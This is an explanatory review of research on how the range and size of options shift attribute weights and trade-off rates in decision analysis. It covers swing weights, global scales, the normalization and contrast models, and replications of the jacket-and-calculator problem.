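| Full | 0.18 | 8.21 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

With full adjustment the Accord wins easily, but with an index of 0.62 the Cavalier is still slightly ahead. At that index, the weight of price has moved only 37% of the way from 0.70 to 0.18, because the index measures changes in q, and q changes much faster than the weight when the weight is large.

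Monat concludes that the index would have to be higher than 0.62 to give the right answer. The Cavalier scores 10 on price and 0 on everything else, and the Accord's scores are the exact opposite, so the Cavalier wins whenever price has more than half the total weight. At an index of 0.63, price has almost exactly half. This threshold falls in the narrow gap between Fischer's result for swing weights and the lowest of his results for trade-offs. The example shows that partial adjustment can lead to the wrong choice, but not how often this happens. Monat grants that low sensitivity often leaves the conclusion of an analysis unchanged, and expects trouble mainly when the options are close together on a heavily weighted attribute.

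### Changing the question or fixing the scale

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had already named two possible remedies in 1978. Analysts could avoid the word "importance" and ask people to compare specific improvements, or they could keep asking about importance but score the options over a fixed range of plausible levels instead of the range covered by the options on the list. Fischer favours comparing improvements, and Monat favours the fixed range.

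Monat calls a scale local if its ends are the worst and best options on the list, and global if they come from the person's experience, hopes or imagination. To build a global scale for price, the analyst asks the buyer what prices would deserve a 10 and a 0. If the answers are $12,000 and $20,000, the three cars score 4.875, 5.000 and 5.125. The scores are close because the $200 gap between the cars' prices is small compared with the $8,000 range, and nobody has to adjust the weights. With all four attributes on global scales and the buyer's original weights, the Accord gets 5.5 points, the Saturn 5.0 and the Cavalier 4.9.

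If people answered perfectly, both remedies would rank the options identically, because shrinking the scores has the same effect on the weighted sum as shrinking the weights. The dispute is about which question people can answer well. An analyst who knows what range a person had in mind can skip the second round of questions and calculate the new weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt report that Otway and Edwards did this in 1977 for an evaluation of nuclear waste sites, because the experts had given their weights for much wider ranges than the actual sites covered.

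Monat argues that people hold general views about importance and don't like to change them. Suppose several bridge designs all far exceed the safety standard. An analyst using a local scale would give safety a tiny weight, because the differences in safety between the designs barely matter. But the person responsible for the bridge still considers safety itself vital. A low weight looks like a shameful admission that safety is unimportant, so the person resists giving one. On a global scale, safety can keep its high weight while all the designs get nearly the same safety score.

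Monat also found that when people rate options, they compare them with others that aren't on the list. When 42 people rated the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88% explained that they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. But the evidence on weights is mixed. In a 1990 study by Goldstein, which Monat cites, students changed their weights for apartments as the range of rents changed, and Goldstein concluded that people do not keep a global sense of importance. Fischer argues that local scales are often more natural, because options that differ in ways a person cares about can look identical on a very wide scale.

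To compare the methods directly, Monat asked 42 students and staff at a US university to evaluate the three cars at updated prices, from $22,900 to $23,100. They used importance weights with global scales, and then swing weights with local scales. Nearly everyone's scores ranked the Accord first under both methods. Everybody's scores put the Saturn above the Cavalier with global scales, but six people's scores reversed that order with swing weights. A similar experiment with televisions gave the expected order for second and third place in 100% of cases with global scales and 77% with swing weights. In a third experiment, with electric guitars, few people gave price a heavy swing weight, and the methods performed about equally well.

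These results are weaker than they look, because Monat decided in advance which order was correct. The Cavalier costs $100 less than the Saturn, and the Saturn gets one more mile per gallon and scores one point higher for style. Someone could reasonably prefer to save the $100. People whose two sets of answers disagreed gave price a median swing weight of 0.33, against 0.11 for the rest. Monat takes this as a sign that they had failed to adjust to the narrow price range, but people who care about saving $100 would also give price a high weight.

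The global method, however, could hardly have produced any other order. On the average scale that Monat's participants built, $100 was worth less than a tenth of a point, so price would have needed at least 13 times the weight of style to put the Cavalier ahead. A fair test would need separate evidence of which car each person wanted.

### What each remedy costs

Global scales are easy to use. In the car experiment, 67% of participants preferred importance weights to swing weights, and everyone could name a best and a worst price. But the prices they named varied widely, from $22,000 to $60,000 for the worst and from $10,000 to $22,000 for the best. Suppose two buyers both give price a weight of 0.4 and both call $18,000 excellent, but one calls $31,000 terrible and the other $60,000. A one-dollar difference in price then changes the second buyer's score by less than a third as much as the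 first's.

That might be a real difference between the two buyers, but the same person can also give different endpoints. Monat gives the example of someone who has seen a dozen eggs sell for between 80 cents and $3.50, but can imagine prices between 10 cents and $10 somewhere on earth. The second range is more than three and a half times as wide as the first. If the person gives price the same weight in both cases, a dime counts for far less on the wider scale. So an importance weight is only right for a global scale if the person had the same endpoints in mind when giving it.

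Monat suspects that people do have such endpoints in mind, at least subconsciously, but says this still needs testing. A finding by Von Nitzsch and Weber counts against the idea, because weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights for ranges the researchers supplied. Monat replies that they never asked people to name the ends of a global scale, so the intuitive ranges were local.

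Swing weights avoid this ambiguity because the endpoints are part of the question. But the task is harder. People do it only partly well, and they may have to repeat it when a new option falls outside the old range. Swing weights also have a bias unrelated to range. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, argue that swing weighting gives too much weight to minor attributes and too little to major ones. They reach the same conclusion about SMART, a simpler method in which people start from the least important attribute and rate the others as multiples of it.

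Weights from trade-offs track the range best, but Fischer found that trade-offs gave the most important attribute more weight than either of the other methods did. This could be a bias in the trade-offs, or the trade-offs could be correcting the bias that Rezaei and colleagues describe. Sun and colleagues' apartment experiment suggests that the bias is at least partly in the trade-offs, since the top attribute's weight changed with the attribute that people used as a reference. In a review of biases in decision analysis, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) agree with Fischer on the main point. They advise analysts to avoid direct questions about importance and to cross-check weights with trade-offs and pricing out.

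Some analysts combine the remedies by asking for swing weights between levels fixed independently of the options. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) describes a method for deciding which data an organisation should collect about its staff. Participants compare improvements in the organisation's ability to make particular decisions, and every improvement runs from "average" to the "top 10%" of organisations. The most important improvement gets 100%, and participants can lay out the rest as cards on a large sheet of paper.

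An additive score has to allow for an attribute's range in both the scores and the weights. Dividing by a wide range makes each unit count for less, and a weight that reflects the same range offsets this, so the rate of substitution is correct. Monat doubts that swing weights belong with global scales because the analyst then seems to allow for the range twice, but both adjustments are needed. Fixed levels also let an analyst add options later without asking for new weights. However, everyone has to know what "average" and "top 10%" look like for each attribute, and two people who picture them differently will be weighing different improvements.

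## How the range of options shown shifts trade-offs

Unlike an attribute's weight, a rate of substitution should stay the same when the range of options shown changes. In experiments it often changes. A wider spread of prices makes people care less about each dollar in some studies and more in others.

### Reading a rate from ratings

To get a trade-off rate from holistic ratings, the analyst divides the effect of price on the rating by the effect of travel time. If a shopper's rating drops one point for each extra $10 and two points for each extra hour of travel, the effects are 0.1 points per dollar and 2 points per hour. Their ratio is 0.05 hours per dollar, or $20 an hour.

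Dividing one effect by the other removes some quirks in how people use the scale. A cautious shopper who compresses every rating toward the middle of the scale shrinks both effects by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. The average across shoppers, however, depends on the units. If one shopper values an hour at $10 and another at $40, the average is $25. In hours per dollar, they average 0.0625, which is $16 an hour. Baron averages the logarithms instead, which gives $20 either way.

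To test for a range effect, an analyst compares the trade-off rates from two lists with different ranges. In Baron's first experiment on time and money, 53 people rated CD players and television sets. Their ratings implied that an hour was worth $43.60 when the price range was narrow and the time range wide, and $46.13 when the price range was wide and the time range narrow. Baron counts this as no effect.

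### Early studies that disagree

That result agreed with Beattie and Baron's 1991 experiments, which mostly found no range effect. The exceptions were mainly attributes whose numbers had no clear link to anything people wanted, such as exam grades. In the same year, Lynch and colleagues found mostly no range effects in hypothetical car purchases, except in one study with novice buyers. Baron finds their results hard to interpret because they measured correlations between attributes and ratings, and a correlation depends on how much an attribute varies as well as on how much people care about it.

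Mellers and Cooke (1994) found range effects with attributes that students understand well, such as an apartment's distance from campus. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, note that the effects also appeared with percentage scores. Percentages run from 0 to 100 regardless of the options shown, so people did not need those options to work out the scale.

In *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* (1996), Mellers and Cooke had people rate apartments or choose between them based on monthly rent and distance to campus. One set of apartments had a narrow range of rents and a wide range of distances, and the other had the reverse. Preferences between the same two apartments reversed from one set to the other, in both ratings and choices. They also reversed between ratings and choices within the same set. Of the 25 apartments that appeared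 in all four combinations of task and set, the one that was closest to campus and most expensive ranked from the 28th percentile to the 80th, depending on the combination.

Some of the disagreement may come from how easily people can judge each attribute. Yeung and Soman (2005), in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, asked 120 students to choose between two handheld computers, one cheaper and one better. Four other models on the page set the range, and the researchers widened the ranges of price and quality together, since better models usually cost more. They made quality easy to judge by showing an overall score alongside the figures for screen size and memory, and price easy to judge by showing a single effective price alongside the monthly payments, surcharges and free gifts.

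On a scale where 9 meant a definite preference for the more expensive model, the results were:

| Easy to judge | Narrow ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | 6.00 | 6.13 |
| Neither | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Price only | 6.27 | 4.53 |
| Quality only | 4.73 | 6.27 |

Preferences moved only when one attribute was easier to judge than the other. Yeung and Soman argue that people use the range to interpret a number they don't understand, so a wide range makes differences on that attribute look small, and people decide by the other attribute instead. When both attributes are equally hard to judge, the two distortions should cancel out. The experiment supports this cancellation only weakly, because people's ratings of the price and quality differences hardly shrank in that condition. Each of the eight groups also had only 15 students.

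This account fits the results for exam grades and novice car buyers, but it fits Mellers and Cooke's apartment results less well, since most students know what a month's rent or a mile's walk means to them.

### Two items that set the range

Baron's second experiment used dollars and minutes, which are about as easy to judge as attributes get. Eighty people considered purchases of audio or video equipment on 56 screens, in random order. The first two purchases on each screen set the range, and the last two were the test. One pair of screens looked like this:

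| Purchase | Narrow prices, wide times | Wide prices, narrow times |
|---|---|---|
| First | $100, 120 minutes | $80, 120 minutes |
| Second | $120, 0 minutes | $120, 60 minutes |
| Third | $120, 60 minutes | $120, 60 minutes |
| Fourth | $100, 120 minutes | $100, 120 minutes |

The last two purchases are identical in both columns. The highest price is always $120 and the longest trip always 120 minutes, so only the ranges differ. Across the screens, people could save $10, $20 or $40 per extra hour of travel in the test pairs.

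On half the screens, people rated the four purchases one at a time. On the other half, they compared the first with the second, then the third with the fourth. Both tasks used a nine-point scale.

The single ratings showed a range effect. People rated the cheaper test purchase 0.30 points above the quicker one when the price range was narrow, but 0.34 points below it when the range was wide. These figures come from 52 people, because a programming error lost the ratings of the other 28. The swing of 0.64 points is modest on a nine-point scale, but it reversed the average preference. Baron found no reliable range effect in the direct comparisons.

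Baron's explanation is that people who rate purchases one at a time still look at all four. After giving a high rating to a purchase with a very low price, they feel obliged to give a lower rating to one without such a low price. People who compare two purchases don't feel this obligation, because the comparison itself provides context.

The table shows how this could work. When the price range is wide, the $80 purchase is clearly better than the $100 one, since both take 120 minutes. When the time range is wide, the purchase that takes no travel is clearly better than the 60-minute one, since both cost $120. In each column, the test purchase that becomes less appealing is the one shown with a clearly better option. People might have been reacting to that better option rather than to the range itself.

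The result for comparisons is encouraging, but it covers only changes in range from one screen to the next. Baron varied the range this way, so everyone saw the same overall spread of prices and times during the session. Mellers and Cooke changed the whole set of apartments and found that choices shifted too. People comparing pairs may be unaffected by the other items on the screen but still be influenced by the full range of items they have seen that day.

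### Two models of a shifting weight

Economists have since turned these effects into formal models. In both of the leading ones, a person acts as if maximizing

score = w(Δ₁)u₁ + w(Δ₂)u₂ + … + w(Δₙ)uₙ

Here u is the value the person places on an option's level of an attribute, and Δ is the range of those values among the options on offer. The function w turns the range into a weight for each unit of value. For a consistent person w is constant, so the ranges don't affect their choices.

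In the relative thinking model of Bushong and colleagues, w falls as the range grows, which is called normalization. A fixed difference looks smaller against a large range, as an inch looks smaller on a yardstick than on a ruler. The earlier focusing model of Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl (2013) instead assumes contrast, where w rises with the range because people notice the attributes on which options differ most.

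If people give price the same importance weight whatever its range, the weight per dollar halves when the range of prices doubles. Bushong and colleagues treat this extreme form of normalization as a limiting case and assume that people normalize less than that. In their model, the full difference across a wide range still counts for more than the full difference across a narrow one.

A set of job contracts shows how the models come apart. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, asked people to rank four contracts, each with a wage and a number of counting tasks. Two of the contracts were the same for everyone:

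| Contract | Wide money | Wide effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best | £4.80 for 9 tasks | £2.70 for 1 task |
| Shorter job | £2.20 for 9 tasks | £2.20 for 9 tasks |
| Better-paid job | £2.70 for 12 tasks | £2.70 for 12 tasks |
| Worst | £0.10 for 12 tasks | £2.20 for 20 tasks |

Nearly everyone should rank the best contract first and the worst last, so the order of the middle two is the informative part. The better-paid of these two pays 50p more for three more tasks. In the wide-money menu, wages span £4.70 and tasks span 3. In the wide-effort menu, wages span 50p and tasks span 19. Both menus have the same average wage (£2.45) and average number of tasks (10.5), which matters because in some rival theories people compare options with the average.

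Take someone who thinks three tasks are exactly as bad as losing 50p, and who would therefore be indifferent between the two jobs. Nineteen tasks are then as bad as losing about £3.17. Bushong and colleagues give an example of a falling weight:

w(Δ) = (1 − ρ) + ρ/(Δ + ξ)

The number ρ sets the strength of relative thinking, with 0 meaning none, and ξ is a positive constant that keeps the weight finite when the range is tiny. If both are 0.5 and value is measured in pounds, a range of £4.70 gets a weight of about 0.60, a range of £3.17 gets 0.64 and a range of 50p gets 1. For contrast, suppose an attribute with a wide range gets a weight of 1.5 and one with a narrow range gets 1.

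| Model | Menu | Extra 50p counts as | Three extra tasks count as | Higher-ranked job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Wide money | 30p | 50p | Shorter |
| Normalization | Wide effort | 50p | 32p | Better paid |
| Contrast | Wide money | 75p | 50p | Better paid |
| Contrast | Wide effort | 50p | 75p | Shorter |

Normalization predicts that more people will prefer the shorter job when the range of wages is wide, while contrast predicts that more will prefer it when the range of tasks is wide. Baron's single ratings were consistent with normalization, because price mattered less when the range of prices was wide.

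The models also make different predictions when one option's advantages are spread across several attributes. Suppose one option is better by 2 units of value on one attribute and 3 on another, and its rival is better by 5 on a third, so the totals are equal. With the weights above, the two smaller advantages together count as 3.3 and the single large one as 3.0, so relative thinking predicts a preference for the first option, whereas focusing predicts a preference for the second. Bondi and colleagues illustrate focusing with a person who chooses Los Angeles over Chicago for the weather, although Chicago is slightly better in most other ways.

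### Evidence for normalization

Bushong and colleagues ran the first version of the contract experiment with 570 online workers in the United States. The middle contracts were $2.20 for 14 tasks and $2.80 for 18. With the wide-effort menu, 46.3% of people ranked the better-paid job above the shorter one, compared with 35.5% with the wide-money menu, a difference of about 11 percentage points in the direction normalization predicts.

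The effect also appeared when the range existed only in people's expectations. In one version of a story, a shopper expects a phone to cost between $490 and $510 and the trip to take between 5 and 55 minutes. In the other, the shopper expects a price between $190 and $810 and a trip of 15 to 45 minutes. In both versions, the phone costs $500, half an hour has gone by, and a clerk offers $5 off for filling in a 15-minute survey. When the expected price range was narrow, 58% of respondents said they would fill in the survey, compared with 44% when it was wide.

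An older source of support is the attraction effect, in which an inferior option draws people towards whichever rival it resembles. Bushong and colleagues give the example of a person who values a day off at $1,000 and is choosing between a job that pays $100,000 with 199 days off and one that pays $110,000 with 189. The two jobs are equally good for this person. Adding a third job that pays $120,000 with 119 days off doubles the range of salaries, from $10,000 to $20,000, but increases the range of days off eightfold, from 10 to 80. Days off lose more weight than salary does, so the person takes the $110,000 job. Under focusing, the person would take the $100,000 job.

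Somerville (2022), in *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested the two models with purchases in a laboratory, where participants saw a high-quality and a low-quality version of several products at various prices. Suppose a shop sells a plain kettle for $20 and a deluxe one for $60, and a customer who would never pay $60 is considering the plain one. The shop then raises the deluxe price to $90. A consistent customer ignores the change. Under normalization, $20 seems like less money, so the customer is more likely to buy the plain kettle. Under contrast, price matters more to the customer, who is then more likely to buy nothing.

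In a supplement, Somerville maps the prices at which one of the three options (high quality, low quality or neither) is never worth choosing and so can only act as a decoy. Price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, as normalization predicts. Somerville fitted a model to the choices and estimates that the average participant would pay around 17% more when a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

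These experiments do not completely isolate the effect of range. The contracts with the wide money range, the phone that might cost $810 and the more expensive kettle all raise the highest amount of money as well as the range. If people also judge amounts in proportion to their overall size, a magnitude effect would shift trade-offs in the same direction. Baron's second experiment avoids this problem because the highest price stayed the same.

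### Evidence for contrast

Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016), in *Differences Attract*, found the opposite pattern with payments spread over time. Online workers chose between two options that each paid some money today, some in one week and $0.50 in two weeks. The first option paid $1.625 today and $0.875 in a week. The second paid $1.25 today and an amount in a week that rose from $1.00 to $1.875 over eight questions. People found the two options roughly equally attractive around the question where they switched to the second.

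The researchers then added a third option to pairs from around that point. In some questions it widened the range of today's payments, which under focusing should make the option with more money today look better. Among 500 people, this raised the share of choices that contradicted the earlier answer by about 6 percentage points compared with control questions, where the third option didn't change the relevant ranges. Widening the range of the one-week payments raised the share by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

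In two further questions, the third option was also a decoy that should have helped the rival option through the attraction effect. The option with more money today still gained about 5 points when focusing favoured it, but focusing had no clear effect on the other option. Andersson and colleagues note that some recent attempts to replicate the attraction effect have failed, and they suspect that focusing sometimes cancels it.

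The conditions may have encouraged contrast, since each option had three payments and people had to choose within 20 seconds to be paid. The published version of *Differences Attract* (2021) describes further experiments that confirm the effect, though it was weaker when the options appeared as numbers instead of graphs and when people had to wait before submitting their choice.

### More attributes and less time

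Bushong and colleagues had suggested how both patterns could be right. People may first decide which attributes to attend to, favouring those with wide ranges, and then judge differences on those attributes relative to the range. In their sketch, two attributes always get half the attention each, so only normalization has an effect. With three attributes whose ranges are 3, 2 and 1, the shares of attention could be a half, a quarter and a quarter. If the second range grows from 2 to 3, it ties with the first, and each of the two attributes gets three eighths. The second attribute's share has then risen by half, while normalization, with the weights used above, lowers its weight by only about 8%, so the contrast effect is larger.

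Bondi and colleagues tested this idea on 1,603 people. About half ranked the contracts in the table above. For the others, each contract also included translating numbers into letters and waiting for a few minutes. The shorter job came with 6 numbers and 5 minutes of waiting, and the better-paid one with 10 numbers and 3 minutes. These extra attributes had the same ranges in both menus. In a later experiment, another 802 people ranked the original two-attribute contracts and could earn a 50p bonus for finishing within 30 seconds.

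The table shows the share of people who ranked the shorter job above the better-paid one.

| Condition | Wide effort | Wide money | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
| Two attributes, time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

A positive difference is evidence of contrast. The study detected no range effect with two attributes and no time limit. Contrast was strong with four attributes, and nearly as strong with two attributes and a time limit. Among people who ranked the best contract first and the worst last, as careful respondents should, the differences in these three conditions were 1.0, 16.4 and 14.7 points, in that order.

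Going from two attributes to four increased contrast by 12.0 points (p = 0.01). The evidence for time pressure was weaker, with an increase of 8.6 points (p = 0.08), although it was stronger among the careful respondents. Bondi and colleagues added the time-pressure groups after seeing the first results, but preregistered the new test.

People may have been inconsistent even though the groups differed by only 0.9 points. Each person saw only one menu, so the difference between the groups equals the share of people whom contrast would have switched minus the share whom normalization would have switched. If 10% would have switched one way and 11% the other, the groups would differ by only one point. People with a strong preference for one of the jobs would not switch, however much the range affected them.

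The result also conflicts with the 11-point normalization effect that Bushong and colleagues found with very similar contracts. Their contracts involved more and harder tasks, so effort may have mattered more. Their participants also came from a different website and ranked the contracts in a median of 19 seconds, against 35 in Bondi and colleagues' study. Haste is a poor explanation for the conflict, though, because when Bondi and colleagues hurried people, the answers moved towards contrast. Bondi and colleagues conclude that normalization in this kind of task depends on details of the design or the sample.

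The sketch by Bushong and colleagues also leaves a result unexplained. It predicts contrast with four attributes but rules it out with two, even though time pressure produced contrast with two. Bondi and colleagues let the strength of focusing depend on mental load as well as the number of attributes. This fits all three results, but they do not specify in advance how much load is enough.

Features of a list other than its range probably matter too. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added an option whose attributes all fell inside the existing ranges. Both range models predict no effect, but choices between the other options shifted. A model in which people compare options two at a time and normalize within each pair fitted the data better.

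The spacing of options within a range also affects how people judge them. According to *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, people find an 18-minute commute less attractive when most of the other commutes on the list take 10 to 13 minutes than when most take 23 to 26, even if the shortest and longest commutes are the same. One explanation is that people partly judge a value by its rank, and 18 minutes ranks worse on the first list.

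### Designing questions around the range

Every list of options has a range, so the simplest precaution for a survey designer is to choose the range deliberately and report it. If the results will inform a decision about trips of 20 to 60 minutes, the survey should cover that same range, and the report should give those limits next to the dollars per hour. The report should also give the spacing of the levels, because lists with the same limits but different spacing can produce different answers.

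Showing every respondent the same range makes their answers comparable, but it hides any range effect because everyone's answers shift together. To measure the effect, the designer can randomly assign respondents to groups that see different ranges, then ask every group about the same test options. If the groups' trade-off rates agree, the rate is more likely to hold for other ranges. If they differ, the designer should report a rate for each range.

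Each respondent should see only one range, as in Bondi and colleagues' design, because the first range a person sees may affect their answers under a second. This requires many respondents. Bondi and colleagues chose groups of 400 to detect an effect of about ten percentage points. The designer should also check what else changes with the range. Adding one extreme option also moves the average, while adding one above and one below can keep the average constant but raises the highest value.

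Other design choices make a range effect less likely. The experiments on contrast suggest using few attributes, showing them as numbers and giving people time. Yeung and Soman's results suggest making all the attributes equally easy to judge, for instance by replacing a set of monthly charges with one total price.

Asking people to compare pairs directly is promising as well, since it removed the effect of neighbouring items in Baron's experiment. But *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes people carrying an exchange rate over from earlier pairs. Someone who has just been trading computer memory at $0.22 per kilobyte may well see $2.50 as a bad deal. Randomizing the order of the pairs spreads this influence across them but does not remove it.

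The sizes of the differences being compared also affect the trade-off. In Baron's first experiment, people compared the difference between two prices with the difference between two travel times, and said how large the smaller difference was as a percentage of the larger. Their answers implied that an hour was worth $15.54 when the question compared $10 with an hour, but $24.06 when it compared $20 with half an hour. If people had ignored the sizes completely, the second figure would have been four times the first, so they adjusted a good deal, but not enough. A designer who relies on direct comparisons should therefore ask about small and large differences on each attribute, and check whether the answers imply the same rate.

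## How the size of the amounts shifts trade-offs

People can value $5 differently even when the range stays the same. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 181 people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator. For about half of them the jacket cost $125 and the calculator $15, and for the rest the prices were swapped. In both versions, a salesman mentions that another branch of the shop, 20 minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would make the trip. When it cost $125, only 29% did.

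In both versions, the shopper chooses between spending $140 and spending $135 plus driving for 20 minutes. The calculator's price also has the same $5 range in both, from $10 to $15 or from $120 to $125. Only the magnitude differs, so this is a magnitude effect with no range effect. People seem to judge the saving as a share of the price, and $5 is a third of $15 but only 4% of $125.

In research on patience, "magnitude effect" refers to a separate finding that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Someone might want $150 in a year to give up $100 today, but only $1,200 in a year to give up $1,000 today. A person who judged money purely by proportion would ask for $1,500 in the second case. People therefore depart from a fixed percentage when deciding whether to wait, even though they rely on percentages too much when shopping.

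### Later versions of the jacket and calculator

Two replications found smaller differences than the original. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the problem to 7,228 people, with the dollar amounts updated for 2014 and the goods changed to a ceramic vase and a wall hanging. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman kept the 1981 prices and gave the problem to about 500 American online workers. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of making the trip for the cheap item divided by the odds for the expensive one, so a ratio of 1 would mean the price made no difference.

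| Study | People | Would travel for cheap item | Would travel for expensive item | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 181 | 68% | 29% | 4.96 |
| Klein and colleagues | 7,228 | 49% | 32% | 2.06 |
| Li and Feldman | 505 | 11% | 7% | 1.79 |

Li and Feldman class their attempt as unsuccessful because the gap between 11% and 7% was not statistically significant. But only 46 people across the two versions said they would travel, so the estimate is very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.96 to 3.35, which includes both no effect and the effect that Klein and colleagues found.

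Li and Feldman point out that a 20-minute drive may now cost more than $5, in which case the trip makes no sense whatever the calculator costs. US consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1981. In a review published with Chambers (2025), *Mental accounting under the microscope*, Barnabas Szaszi calls this explanation very plausible and says he would not count the result as a failed replication. Klein and colleagues avoided the problem by updating the prices, so their odds ratio of about 2 is probably the better guide. On that evidence, the effect is real but much weaker than it looked in 1981.

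Li and Feldman also repeated an experiment on how much people would pay to avoid waiting for tickets. In the original, which France Leclerc and colleagues published in 1995, people would pay $3.60 on average when the ticket cost $15 and twice as much when it was more expensive. In the replication, they would pay $8.14 to avoid the wait when the ticket cost $15 and $10.34 when it cost $40. The wait was the same, so a higher ticket price again made time seem more valuable, but by 27% instead of 100%.

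Both problems are among the findings on mental accounting, the way people sort and keep track of money in their heads. Overall, these findings have held up well. In *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, Priolo, Stablum and colleagues (2026) tested 5,589 people and found that every scenario replicated, although some effects may be weaker in lower-income countries.

### Tripling the price

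A yes-or-no question about one trip shows that the rate of substitution changes, but not by how much. To measure the size of the change, Baron based his first time-and-money experiment on the jacket problem. His 53 participants, nearly all of them students, considered CD players that cost about $100 and television sets that cost three times as much. (The chapter gives the multiplier as four in one place, but the prices it lists differ by a factor of three.) Participants gave holistic ratings, stated their willingness to pay, and compared intervals of money and time directly.

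The willingness-to-pay questions give the clearest results. The table shows the average value of an hour that people's answers imply.

| Question | CD player | Television | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay more to cut the trip from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes | $15.68 | $29.44 | 1.88 |
| Pay more to cut the trip from 1.5 hours to 1 hour | $21.63 | $38.86 | 1.80 |
| Travel longer to save $20 (CD player) or $60 (television) | $39.56 | $76.02 | 1.92 |
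| Travel longer to save $10 (CD player) or $30 (television) | $30.52 | $60.84 | 1.99 |

A person with a stable rate of substitution would value an hour equally in both columns, for a ratio of 1. A person who thought purely in proportions would have a ratio of 3. They would spend the same extra travel time to get $20 off a $110 CD player as $60 off a $330 television, because both discounts are 18%, so they would value an hour three times as highly when buying the television. The actual ratios, from 1.8 to 2.0, are slightly above the multiplicative midpoint between 1 and 3, which is about 1.73.

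People would travel about 30 minutes longer to save $20 on the CD player. At the same rate, they should have been willing to travel 90 minutes longer to save $60 on the television, but they would travel only about 47 minutes longer.

That question leaves open whether people judged the $60 saving against the price of the television or paid too little attention to the size of the saving. The questions about paying for a shorter trip rule out the second explanation, because the time saved is the same for both products. People would pay $15.68 to save an hour on the way to a $90 CD player and $29.44 to save an hour on the way to a $270 television. Those amounts are 17% and 11% of the price, so people were not applying a fixed percentage.

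A shopper's finances cannot easily explain the difference. Someone who has just spent $270 has less money left than someone who has spent $90, so if anything each remaining dollar should matter more to them, and they should value an hour at fewer dollars. But a television is a different product and perhaps harder to bring home, which could explain part of the gap. The jacket problem avoids this weakness because the discount is always on the calculator.

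Direct comparisons of intervals gave a similar result. An hour's value rose from $15.54 for the CD player to $25.83 for the television in one pair of questions, and from $24.06 to $56.47 in the other. The ratios are 1.7 and 2.3, but the price difference tripled along with the price, so these comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

For the rating task, the online text of Baron's chapter gives the value of an hour as $20.32 when prices were high and $89.33 when they were low. That would mean people cared more about each dollar when the product was more expensive. The chapter's summary and the results from the other two tasks show the opposite, so the labels on the two figures are probably swapped.

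Swapping them leaves some doubt, because an hour would then be worth 4.4 times as much for televisions as for CD players, while purely proportional thinking would give a ratio of only 3. A ratio near 3 would be unsurprising here, since the instructions told people to use the entire nine-point scale and named the worst and best items in each list. Anyone who spreads both lists over the same nine points will lower the rating as much for an extra $30 on a television as for an extra $10 on a CD player. The ratings therefore probably show a magnitude effect, but its size is uncertain.

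### Separating magnitude from range

Tripling every price also triples the range, so Baron's first experiment mixes magnitude effects with range effects, as did his earlier work with Beattie and the experiments by Mellers and Cooke.

In his second experiment, he showed people four purchases per screen and added $100 to every price on half the screens to separate the effect of magnitude from that of range. Prices that had run from $80 to $120 now ran from $180 to $220, but the range stayed at $40. He found no significant magnitude effect, whether people rated the purchases one at a time or compared them in pairs.

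This change was smaller than those in the other experiments. The highest price less than doubled, from $120 to $220, whereas the televisions cost three times as much as the CD players and the expensive calculator cost eight times as much as the cheap one. The screens also appeared in random order, so people saw both sets of prices throughout the session and may have judged them all against the same range of prices. A moderate magnitude effect could have gone unnoticed.

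Another explanation, from Baron, is that the magnitude effect depends on people treating zero as the low end of the scale. A shopper who knows only that a calculator costs $125 has little to compare a $5 saving with except the full price, which is the distance from zero to $125. If the shopper sees prices of $80 and $120 together, they can compare a saving with the $40 difference, and a range effect replaces the magnitude effect.

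Cunningham (2016), in *Relative Thinking*, points out that people choosing between products of different price and quality can often buy nothing, paying zero for zero quality, even when that option isn't listed. If they count it as one of the options, the lowest value of each attribute is zero, so the attribute's range equals its magnitude. A model in which only the range matters, such as relative thinking, would then predict what looks like a magnitude effect.

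The idea of an implicit zero fits both the jacket problem and Baron's second experiment, but it fits the ratings in his first experiment less well. Each list in that experiment began with its worst and best items, so people could see both ends of the price range, yet their ratings apparently changed with magnitude but not with range alone. Baron offers the explanation tentatively and says that researchers still do not understand what causes a range effect when magnitude is constant.

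In practice, it matters more that the trade-off rate can change than that we are unsure why. Baron argues that a magnitude effect would appear in any of these tasks if the amounts varied enough. The value of time inferred from the television questions was roughly twice that from the CD player questions, and the answers give no way to tell which is right.

### Differences mistaken for ratios

Young children asked about the number of objects in a row often answer as if asked about the row's length. Baron thinks adults similarly confuse differences with ratios. A change that is large as a ratio tends to be large as a difference too, so the confusion often does no harm and people don't notice it.

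He sees the same mistake in discussions of drug risks. Suppose one drug raises the risk of a cancer from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and another raises the risk of an equally serious cancer from 10% to 11%. The first drug doubles the risk, while the second raises it by only a tenth. But among 10,000 patients, the first causes one extra case and the second causes 100. A patient deciding whether to take either drug should care about the number of extra cases.

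People also think proportionally about goods that have no set price. In an earlier experiment that Baron describes, people said how much they would pay for government medical insurance covering various diseases. They would pay less when more patients could not be cured, even though the number of cures was the same, because the cures seemed small next to the number of people who would stay ill.

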